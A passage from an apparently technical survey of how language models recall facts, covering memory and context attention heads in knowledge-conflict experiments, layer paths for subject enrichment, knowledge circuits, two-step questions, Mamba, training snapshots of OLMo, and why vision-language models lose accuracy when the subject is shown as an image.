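The large effect came with a factor of −0.7, which worked best on the tuning prompts. A factor of zero would have removed the head, but this one made it subtract much of what it normally adds. The change also raised the share of answers that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" from 13% to 91%, and most of that 91% went on to name the stated city. A model that has started to repeat the prompt's first sentence can easily finish it the same way, so part of the effect may come from more copying in general and not from the loss of "Warsaw".

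L15H7's OV matrix mostly writes words about places, such as "Italy" and "Naples", much like the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave both the true answer and the answer stated in the prompt less often. The head therefore seems to handle geography rather than act as a general switch between memory and prompt.

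### Two ways to favour the true answer

The difference $D_h$ does not distinguish a head that raises the score of "Warsaw" from one that lowers the score of "London". Suppose the other components give "Warsaw" a score of 10 and "London" a score of 12.

| | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Other components | 10 | 12 |
| With a head that recalls Warsaw | 13 | 12 |
| With a head that suppresses London | 10 | 9 |

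Both heads have a $D_h$ of 3 and make "Warsaw" the answer, but only the first recalls a stored fact. The place names in L15H7's weights don't show which kind of head it is, because a head that lowers the scores of cities would also have place names in its weights.

The two heads respond differently to a true statement. If the prompt says that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the first head still raises "Warsaw", but the second now lowers it.

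### Heads that suppress copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts from CounterFact in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model copied the false answer in 96% of cases.

The logit lens shows the true answer most clearly at the subject in early layers and the false answer most clearly at its own position, as expected, since the vector there starts out as the embedding of "Google". Both become prominent at the last token after six or seven of the 12 layers. Attention contributes more than MLP layers to the false answer's lead. Two heads supply 75% of attention's contribution in layer 7, and two others supply 65% of it in layer 9.

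In GPT-2 small, two later heads, L10H7 and L11H10, account for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution toward the true answer, "Apple", over "Google". They attend mainly to "Google", not to "iPhone", and each lowers the logit of "Google" by more than 1 but does little to raise that of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention of these two heads from the last token to the false answer by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. (The multiplied weights can exceed 1, which never happens in an ordinary run.)

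*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* ran the test with true statements. When the prompt included the fact that Apple developed the iPhone, strengthening the same heads made both models less accurate. At a factor of ten, each model answered correctly less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also" instead. These heads suppress copying whether or not the copied answer is true.

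If the heads only suppress copying, the true answer must come from elsewhere, often from the subject's own name. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of those others, it gave neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt. In Pythia, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40% even when the subject didn't contain the answer, so suppressing copying can also lead the model to output a fact it recalled.

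Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another flaw in the data. GPT-2 small was supposed to answer all 10,000 prompts correctly when the false statement was left out, but it did so for only 5,179. They reproduced the main results after removing the prompts it got wrong. They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and kept 4,329 prompts for which GPT-2 small gave one of the two answers.

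| Attention to the stated answer | True answer | Stated answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Multiplied by five in L10H7 and L11H10 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The change removed almost 2,000 stated answers but added only about 600 true ones, as we would expect if the heads suppress the stated answer without supplying the true one. In the first row, where the prompt repeated the sentence, GPT-2 small gave the true answer only 5% of the time. Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence had about as large an effect as changing the heads, although the two sets of prompts are not identical.

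### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found heads that do seem to supply the true answer. Like Yu and colleagues, they used prompts about capitals. They began with attention knockout in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and found that the last token depended on the question's relation words first and on its subject later, as in the three-stage account.

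In the middle and late layers, the model also read from the false statement. When it was going to answer "Warsaw", blocking attention to "London" made "Warsaw" more likely, and blocking attention to "Poland" in the same statement made it less likely. So a false statement about Poland gives the model another place to read the true capital from. Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the third stage, when different heads extract different answers.

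They then ranked heads by how much each answer depended on them, calling the top 5% for the recalled answer memory heads and the top 5% for the stated answer context heads. When they decoded the heads' outputs, the true capital ranked first much more often for memory heads than for context heads, and the reverse held for the stated capital. Decoding gives better evidence of recall than a difference between two scores because it shows what the heads output.

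Finally, they set the outputs of selected heads to zero. They removed heads that worked against the true answer to encourage recall, and heads that worked against the answer stated in the prompt to encourage copying.

| Model | True capital, before and after encouraging recall | Stated capital, before and after encouraging copying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59%, 98% | 41%, 69% |
| GPT-J | 38%, 93% | 63%, 99% |
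| Llama 2 7B | 46%, 98% | 54%, 97% |

Multiplying the heads' output by zero, unlike multiplying it by −0.7, adds nothing artificial to the residual stream. The true capital must therefore have been available from the remaining components, and the removed heads had kept the model from answering with it. Heads chosen using prompts about capitals also worked for other relations, but often less well. In GPT-2 XL, encouraging recall raised the share of true answers about countries only from 37% to 51%.

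A correct answer in a conflict doesn't always come from memory. When the prompt contained one true and one false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one in 97.6% of cases. Knockout experiments indicated that the model copied this answer from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country.

### Do heads keep the same role?

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that many heads favour the stored fact in some prompts and the context in others, so they can't be cleanly divided into memory heads and context heads. Using Gemma-2b and a prompt with a single false sentence, they removed one head at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the capital stated in the prompt. When they replaced the sentence with a longer, coherent passage that supported the same false claim, removing two of the four heads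 instead lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13.

Removing several heads at once was also unreliable. With the longer passages, the true capital had an average probability of 0.03. Removing the best single head raised this to 0.12 and removing three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes what later heads receive, so a head that was harmful in the original run may be useful in the altered one.

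Li and colleagues show how this can happen in a two-layer transformer they construct, where one head in the second layer both recalls facts and copies from the prompt. It can copy only if a head in the first layer has marked the word to copy. Without the first-layer head, the second-layer head only recalls the fact, so removing both would lose the answer the researcher wanted. As a remedy, they run the model twice, saving the outputs of a few heads in an unaltered first run and adding scaled versions of them in the second. On the longer passages, this raised Gemma's average accuracy over six relations from 0.2% to 73.4%, while the method of Jin and colleagues reached 42.4%.

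A head's role can also change with the topic. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* describes a head in Pythia-6.9B, L24H5, that favours the answer stated in the prompt for locations and the true answer for languages. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the answer stated in the prompt. Switching it off, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. The choice between answers may depend on more heads in this model, or direct logit attribution may not identify the right ones.

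Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, instead changed the input to the heads, using models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, T5Gemma and OLMo 2 families. For each model, they averaged the vectors at a false answer in sentences unrelated to the question, then subtracted the average from sentences that stated the false answer as fact. They added this difference to the vector at the false answer in the prompt. This raised the share of cases in which the models recalled the true answer despite the false statement from almost none to as much as 66% in Gemma 2, 74% in T5Gemma and 36% in OLMo 2.

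Adding the vector to encourage recall worked only at the stated answer's own tokens, needed a factor of 30 and made the output less fluent. Subtracting it to encourage copying needed a factor of only 3 and worked at several positions. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. But their instructions told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues could push most models strongly in either direction, which also suggests that recall isn't always harder to induce.

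The balance between copying and recall also depends heavily on wording. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models, including the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Larger models still tended to rely more on memory. But in Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a phrase such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of recalled answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8b, inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93%. In many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of text reduced copying.

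Fouilhé and colleagues did not test individual heads, but a paragraph on plant cells shifted one Pythia model about as much as reversing the memory head shifted another. A head's effect in one template is therefore weak evidence of its effect in others.

### Do the same heads matter when nothing contradicts the fact?

These interventions provide stronger evidence than direct logit attribution because they show that changing a head can change the answer. But when the prompt contradicts the stored fact, a head can look decisive even if its contribution is small. Suppose that "Warsaw" scores 12 and "London" scores 10, and that one head supplies 3 of Warsaw's 12 points. Removing that head makes the model answer "London", although other components supplied three quarters of Warsaw's score. Without the false statement in the prompt, the model might still answer "Warsaw" after the head is removed.

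A head that causes recall should also matter when the prompt states no answer. Elhelo and Geva tested this more directly by removing heads from Pythia 12B, after which the model could no longer name capitals even when the prompt contained no false statement. But they removed many heads at once, so the result doesn't show that any one of them is essential.

Li and colleagues also tested ordinary prompts after using Jin and colleagues' method to remove heads that favour copying. If these heads only copied, removing them should not have changed accuracy. Average accuracy fell only slightly in Llama 2 7B, from 82.5% to 80.6%, but it fell from 78% to 61% in Gemma-2b. On prompts about who wrote a book, Gemma's accuracy fell from 73% to 33%. Some of the heads that help Gemma copy a false answer apparently also help it recall true ones.

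None of these tests shows how the relation guides recall. The false statement and the question always concern the same relation, so the tests can't distinguish a head that writes "Warsaw" because the question is about a capital from one that writes it whenever it attends to "Poland".

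## How far does the three-stage account hold for other facts, prompts and models?

Geva and colleagues tested the three-stage account on a narrow range of cases. They used two models, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and checked only the first token of each answer. Even with these restrictions, no attention update ranked the answer first for 32% of the GPT-2 XL prompts and 23% of the GPT-J prompts. Later experiments on other models and kinds of prompt mostly support the order of the stages, but they complicate the account of how attributes are added to the subject's representation and whether attention or MLP layers select among them.

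### Which layers have to process the subject?

Hochman and colleagues studied subject enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts for each model. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

They use an operation called lock to find out when the subject's vectors are ready. It copies the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every higher layer, while the model processes the rest of the prompt as usual:

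$$x_e^{k} \leftarrow x_e^{\ell} \quad \text{for all } k > \ell$$

$e$ stands for the subject's positions and $\ell$ for the layer being locked. If the vectors are locked too early, the model gives an answer such as "The". In the paper's illustration, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the vectors can be locked and the model still answers "German", so no later layer needs to process the name.

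A second operation, isolate, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. The researchers run a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They let only a few chosen layers process Merkel, each taking its input from the previous chosen layer, and fill the skipped layers with vectors from the Gates prompt. When they passed Merkel's embedding straight to layer 5, the model answered "English", so at least one of the skipped layers was necessary. When they passed it to layer 4 instead, the model still answered "German", and from layer 4 they could skip to layer 8. Repeating this search gives a path from which they can't remove any layer without losing the answer.

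| Average or share of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where the path ends (counting from 0) | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

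In Llama, the subject is usually ready after about a sixth of the layers. Geva and colleagues found that the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL keeps rising almost to the last layer. Much of the later enrichment may therefore be unnecessary for the requested fact. However, lock only tests whether the right answer remains the top prediction, and later layers could still make that answer more probable.

To find the alternative paths, the researchers removed the limit on where a path could end. These paths skip many of the early layers that the model normally uses. For about a third of prompts, the start of the normal path also worked with the end of the alternative one. It isn't clear that the model uses any of these alternatives in an ordinary run. Their depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers contained Merkel's own most recent vector instead of Gates's, Llama's alternative paths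 ended almost four layers later.

These results revise the first stage of the account. A fact about Merkel doesn't seem to be stored in one layer, or even in one fixed series of layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest this could help explain why the best place to edit a fact often differs from where researchers locate it.

The results are largely consistent with the rest of the account. When the researchers replaced Merkel's vectors with Gates's just after the path ended, both models no longer gave the answer in more than 99% of cases. The models therefore still had to move information from the subject to later words after enrichment, as attribute extraction requires. The experiments don't test which heads do this or when information about the relation arrives.

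Some reading happens earlier than the account suggests. In Llama, the subject's finished vectors were enough on their own in only 56% of cases. In the others, later words also depended on information from the subject in earlier layers. For about 15% of paths in both models, they depended on it as early as layer 0, before the model is likely to have retrieved anything about the person. This early information might just be part of the name, or a sign that the subject is a person.

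### What happens when other components compensate

Redundancy is also a problem for experiments that remove attention heads. Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier findings. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a "hydra effect", in which redundant components become active when researchers disable the main ones. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup heads in a task about choosing the right name, which do the main heads' job only when those heads are disrupted. This kind of compensation is called self-repair, although the model's weights don't change.

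Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of "Apple". If a researcher removes that head and a later head compensates by adding 2 more than usual, the logit falls by only 1. This drop measures how much the model depends on the removed head. Direct logit attribution on the original run would instead give 3, the amount the head normally contributes.

A small drop after ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head plays no part in recall, while a large drop is better evidence that it matters and may understate its usual contribution. Removing many heads at once leaves fewer to compensate, which may be partly why Elhelo and Geva saw such large effects in Pythia 12B. Chughtai and colleagues avoided the problem by removing only the heads' direct effects.

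### Searching for the whole circuit

Components can also be studied together. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge is one component's contribution to another's input. They set each edge to zero in turn and measure how much the log probability of the answer $a$ falls:

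$$S(\text{edge}) = \log p(a) - \log p_{\text{without edge}}(a)$$

If the fall is below a threshold, they delete the edge permanently and test the next one. They call what remains a knowledge circuit.

Because deletions accumulate, a redundant model may have several possible circuits for the same fact. If two edges carry the same information, deleting one has little effect, but the other then becomes essential. The search would keep only one of them, although the model normally uses both. A knowledge circuit is thus better evidence of what is enough for recall than of everything involved in it.

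Yao and colleagues built circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium, each with less than 10% of the original graph. On the facts used to build them, the circuits ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens 73% of the time, against 98% for the full model. On other facts, the circuits scored slightly higher than the full model (47% against 44%), and random circuits of the same size scored zero. For countries' languages, the score rose from 16% with the full model to 75% with the circuit, but for the colour of a fruit's inside it fell from 93% to 13%.

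The researchers suggest that a circuit leaves out other components that add noise. Another possibility is that some circuits mainly promote answers of the right type. Few languages are common enough to be likely answers, so a circuit that promotes languages in general could often get the right one into the top ten without retrieving anything about the country.

One circuit contains heads that resemble those in the three-stage account. For "The official language of France is", head L14H13 attends to the relation and writes words such as "language". Head L14H7 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". "France" has almost no probability at the last token, so L14H7 seems to extract the attribute rather than copy the subject's name. The main input that activates L14H7 comes from an earlier relation head, L7H14, whose output includes "Arabic" and other languages. Yao and colleagues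 suspect, but haven't confirmed, that L7H14 signals L14H7 to activate. If so, a relation head would help select the attribute as well as raise the scores of possible answers.

### Does the order of subject and relation matter?

When the subject comes first, the model can distinguish "Mozart's mother is" (Maria) from "Mozart's father is" (Leopold) only at positions after the subject. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) traced which neurons and parts of attention heads raised the answer's score in Llama 2 7B on 889 prompts of this form.

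Yu and colleagues found that the last token takes information from the relation word as well as from the subject. In roughly layers 7 to 20, the model brings out features of Mozart that include both parents. In layers 20 to 31, attention and MLP layers combine those features with "mother" to produce "Maria". They therefore describe four stages, in which enrichment and extraction happen first for the subject and then again at the relation word and last token. To check this, they compared the two parents' scores. The vector at the subject did not favour the correct parent, but the vectors at the relation word and last token increasingly did.

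This extends what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, where relation words sometimes carried facts about the subject. It also means extraction isn't always a single transfer from the subject to the last token.

If the relation comes first, as in "The mother of Mozart is", the model could begin to select the attribute at the subject, before any head at the last token acts. Hochman and colleagues found no strong difference in the paths when the relation came second, but few of their prompts had that order. Agarwal's prompts put the relation first, yet the relation still controlled the last token before the subject did. So the order in which the relation and subject reach the last token seems fairly robust, but where the model combines them depends more on the wording.

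### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 such prompts for *Hopping Too Late* and tested four Llama and two Pythia models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They excluded prompts that a model could complete without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may simply associate her with the song.

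A method called Patchscopes reads the vectors by inserting each one into a separate prompt. The prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and the vector goes where the next name would be. If the model then names and describes John Lennon, the vector contains enough information to identify him.

For prompts that the models completed correctly, the vector at "Imagine" identified the intermediate person or thing (here Lennon) in 46 to 75% of cases, and the final answer appeared at the last token in 71 to 86%. In the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, the intermediate first appeared at layer 5 to 9 on average, and the final answer around layers 14 to 17. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the averages were layer 27 for the intermediate and layer 31 for the final answer.

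The models thus seem to complete the first step at "Imagine" and the second at the last token. They may select Lennon at the subject because the relation comes before it. But his connection to the song is also one of the most prominent facts about it, so enrichment might add that information there whatever the question. Comparing prompts about the same song with different first relations would help distinguish these explanations.

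Models often store both facts and still fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues suspect that the first step sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers lack the information needed for the second step. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and ran the model again from there. For 32 to 66% of the wrongly answered prompts, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

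This supports their explanation, although a prompt counts as fixed if any of hundreds of layer pairs works. Their evidence about timing is weaker, because the intermediate answer appeared later in failed prompts in only four of the six models, and by at most three layers.

Yu and colleagues describe a more specific cause of errors on prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In 568 cases involving only people, Llama 2 7B preferred the right answer ("Leopold") in 52% and the intermediate person ("Maria") in 42%. The vector at "mother" is the same as in the one-step prompt "Mozart's mother is", so in the upper layers it already promotes "Maria". If information from that vector reaches the last token at layer 28, only three layers remain for computing Maria's husband, and the transfer boosts "Maria" more than "Leopold".

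To fix this, they added a component that lets an early layer, on a second run of the model, attend to vectors from higher layers of the first run. Training this component at layer 6 raised accuracy on two-step questions from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar gains in three other models. Some of the gain may come from training on this kind of question, since the comparison is with the original models, which did not have this training. But in the Mozart example, the component learned to bring vectors from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" back to layer 6 at the last token, as their explanation predicts.

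A model can also avoid the problem by writing out the intermediate answer. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can process the name from its first layer. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports that answering step by step greatly improved recall of facts in two-step questions. It attributes more than a third of reasoning errors to failures to retrieve a fact.

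Two-step questions also change the balance between attention and MLP layers. On correctly answered prompts, Biran and colleagues found that an attention update ranked the answer first in 10 to 29% of cases, and an MLP update did so in 18 to 69%. The MLP figure was higher in all six models, the reverse of what Geva and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Since Pythia's design is close to GPT-J's, the kind of question probably explains some of the difference. The second step may rely more on applying a function to a name at the last token, as Merullo and colleagues described, and less on reading a finished attribute from an earlier position.

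### Questions that don't name the relation

People rarely phrase questions as "X is owned by". Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, studied questions such as "Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines?". Gemma 2 9B answers in several sentences, beginning with "Harry Potter is a fictional character". The question doesn't specify which attribute of Harry Potter is relevant, so the model has to select "fictional character" over "wizard", which is equally true but less helpful.

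The researchers used the logit lens on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The vectors at "Harry Potter" contained both the attribute the model went on to use and alternatives such as "wizard". The same attributes appeared at the end of the question, where the useful one was more prominent. When the model was about to write "fictional", attention updates contained both kinds of attribute without clearly favouring either. MLP updates favoured the useful one in almost every layer, most strongly in layer 37 of 42.

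Wang and colleagues conclude that attention retrieves a set of candidates and the MLP layers rerank them. Yan and Jia similarly found that MLP layers promoted the answers far more than attention did for lists of cities and songs. Removing the ten most important heads cut the probability of the chosen attribute or final answer by 30 to 60%, compared with at most 2% for ten random heads. Removing the MLP at layer 37 cut the probability of the chosen attribute by 42%. Both components therefore matter, but attention seems less selective here than in the original account, perhaps because the words just before the answer, "Harry Potter is a", leave the choice of attribute open.

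Wrong answers often come from choosing the wrong attribute. The researchers read all 167 of Gemma's failures on one dataset and found that 74% involved an irrelevant or incorrect attribute. For instance, the model rejected Persephone as a consultant to a landscape architect because she is the goddess of the underworld, without using her connection with vegetation. The right attribute was usually among the model's top five tokens, so the model seems to have stored the fact but ranked it too low.

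Yao and colleagues saw a similar error in GPT-2 Medium. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" were gaining strength at the last token until head L15H10 extracted "Malaysian". This single example shows how recall can fail in the third stage after the earlier stages have supplied the right answer.

### Other architectures and model families

Mamba has neither attention heads nor MLP layers. Each of its blocks has a part that carries information forward from earlier words and a gate that controls how much of that information passes through. If the stages of recall depended on a transformer's particular components, we might expect Mamba to recall facts differently.

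*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* reports a similar division between positions. In patching experiments on 400 facts, the vector at the last subject token had a strong effect up to about layer 46 of Mamba-2.8b. After that it had little effect, and the vector at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect instead. The change was sharper than in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. But no component of Mamba matters mainly at the subject position, the way MLP layers do in transformers. The final matrix of each block was the most important part at both positions.

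The knockout evidence is less precise for Mamba than for transformers, because the researchers couldn't block the connection between two chosen words and instead stopped a word from passing information to all later words. Blocking the subject in layers 43 to 48 damaged the answer. This is consistent with the last token reading from the subject in late layers, but the words in between lost the information too. The researchers speculate that reading text from left to right produces this pattern in any architecture, because a model can't recognise a whole name until it reaches the end of it.

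The broad pattern is similar across transformers, but the details differ. The paths Hochman and colleagues found were longer and skipped more layers in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.1. Yao and colleagues found that the answer rose to the top within a few layers in TinyLlama but rose gradually in GPT-2. The ablation results in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* differed more sharply between Llama and Qwen models.

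Differences between relations may matter as much as differences between models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, the probes' scores varied far more between relations than between models, and mostly the same relations were easy or hard in every model. Probes were also more precise for relations whose signal was concentrated in fewer heads. So a mechanism that researchers find for capitals in several models may still not hold for other relations.

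### How recall heads form during training

All of these experiments examine fully trained models. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) instead follows OLMo-7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. It compares 40 snapshots from the first third of training with the final model, using 160 facts about places, people and other subjects.

For each token that the model predicted, they traced back through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. This method removes no components, so self-repair cannot distort the result. They then sorted the 1,024 attention heads by how widely they contributed. General heads help predict tokens throughout the sentence, entity heads help predict names and answers, relation-answer heads help predict the answers for a particular relation, and fact-answer heads help predict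 the answer to a particular fact.

| Attention heads | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including entity heads | 113 | 423 |

Most of the active heads were general at first, and specialised ones became common later. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of keeping its role, but a fact-answer head had only a 48% chance. The fact-answer heads in the last snapshot also differed greatly from those in the final model. Of all the heads in either group, about 20% were in both. This comparison spans more than two thirds of training, so the change may have been gradual. Some of the turnover may also come from heads whose contribution stays so close to the threshold that a minor change moves it across.

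MLP layers were steadier than attention heads, and most kept a general role. But the method treats each layer as one unit, and a layer with thousands of neurons can contribute to almost every word even if many of its neurons specialise. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the contrast.

The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places and sports after about 100 billion tokens of training text, but on names of authors, directors and chief executives only after about 290 billion. By then, the right name was often among the top ten candidates even when it wasn't first. This resembles the relation-only stage that Nichani and colleagues predict. It doesn't show that Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads form before their subject heads, because Hakimi and colleagues sorted heads by which predictions they support, not by which words they read from.

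## Does the same mechanism work when the subject is shown in an image?

When a user shows a vision-language model (VLM) a photo of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks "In which country is this glacier?", the model has to recognise the glacier before it can recall that it is in Argentina. Some VLMs seem to do this with the same layers they use when the question names the glacier. Others often get the country wrong even though they can name the glacier. The leading explanation is that they recognise it too late for subject enrichment.

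### How an image enters a language model

A VLM usually contains a vision encoder, a separate network that divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. In adapter models such as LLaVA, a widely studied open family, developers start with a finished text model and a finished encoder. They then train a small network, the adapter, to convert the encoder's vectors into a form that the text model can process:

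$$[v_1, \dots, v_{576}] = W\, g(\text{image})$$

Here $g$ is the vision encoder and $W$ is the adapter, which in the simplest version is a single matrix. The text model receives the 576 resulting vectors, called visual tokens, as if they were words at the start of the prompt. In LLaVA, this training also adjusts the text model's weights.

Developers instead train native models, such as Gemma 3, on images and text together from the beginning. Cross-attention models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, have extra attention blocks that let text tokens attend directly to the image encoder's vectors, so the image takes up no positions in the prompt.

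None of these designs provides a last subject token, such as "Glacier" in "Perito Moreno Glacier", for the early MLP layers to enrich. In a photo, the glacier covers many patches, and the encoder has already mixed information between them, so no single position marks the end of the subject. The closest equivalent may be a phrase in the question, such as "this glacier". Attention can bring information about the image to that phrase, but the MLP layers can enrich it only after it arrives.

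LLaVA's visual tokens also differ from word embeddings. *Too Late to Recall* reports average absolute cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.08 between the two in three LLaVA models. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, since the token for a patch of ice, for example, should be unlike most words in the vocabulary anyway.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two questions about each subject. They asked each model to name the subjects and kept only those it recognised. They then asked each question twice, once with the name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") and once with the image ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?").

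| Model | Subjects recognised | Correct from the name | Correct from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has the largest drop, 18 percentage points, which is 39% of its accuracy. A photo can also make a question easier. For example, if an athlete is wearing the shirt of the French national team, a model can guess that the athlete speaks French. Qwen2-VL correctly answered 44.5% of questions about paintings from the image but 27.6% from the title. Without the paintings, its average drop would be about 7 points instead of 4.

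*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap. Seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families answered an average of 84.7% of questions correctly when the subject was named and 42.05% when it was shown in an image. The images showed landmarks, dishes, everyday objects and handwritten digits.

Stricter filtering explains part of the difference. Ashok and colleagues kept a question only if the model recognised the subject and answered correctly when given both the name and the image. This makes a high score from the name almost certain. They also removed questions the model could answer when the image was random noise, which lowers the score from the image by excluding lucky guesses. So their result is roughly that models fail to use half of the facts they demonstrably know, whereas PopVQA also includes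 facts the model may not know.

The average also covers sums such as "the digit in the image + 17", where accuracy fell from 98.7% to 31.3%. These sums require arithmetic rather than recall of a fact, so these models may have a more general difficulty using what they recognise.

*Too Late to Recall* compares 14 VLMs with the text models they are built on. The researchers wrote questions about images from Wikipedia and discarded those whose subject the VLM could not name. They gave the VLM the image and the text model the subject's name, until each pair had answered 1,000 questions. Native models have no separate text model, so for these the researchers compared two versions of the question. The table shows nine of the 14 VLMs.

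| Model | How the image enters | Correct from the name | Correct from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% |
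| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse when the subject was shown in an image. Some of these drops were small, and a drop of 2 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. All the large drops were in adapter models, but not every adapter model had one. The researchers suggest that Qwen2.5-VL avoided a large drop because its developers trained it on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data.

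Training a text model to accept images could also damage its memory for facts, which would lower the VLM's score in this comparison even if it recognized every subject. PopVQA rules this out as the whole explanation because it tests the same VLM with the name and with the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the relative loss is similar in the two studies, at 39% and 37%.

### The late-recognition explanation

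*Too Late to Recall* argues that the LLaVA models identify who or what is in the image only after the layers that would normally enrich the subject. A similar problem can occur with two-step questions in text, where the model may identify the intermediate person too late.

To find out which layers matter, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name or to the visual tokens, which changed the model's prediction. They then estimated how much each component's original output would help to undo the change:

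$$a = \Big|\sum_d G_d\,\big(H_d^{\text{clean}} - H_d^{\text{noisy}}\big)\Big|$$

$H$ is the output of an MLP or attention layer at one position, and the sum is over the numbers in that output. The gradient $G$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to each number. A component scores highly if the noise changed its output a lot and the prediction depends on that output.

With an image as input, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same two sites as the text models, an early one at the subject and a late one at the last token. Three LLaVA models showed only the late one.

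The test used only questions that the model answered correctly, so the LLaVA models can sometimes recall a fact without the early site. This fits the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of LLaVA-MORE. Late recognition may therefore make recall less reliable but not impossible.

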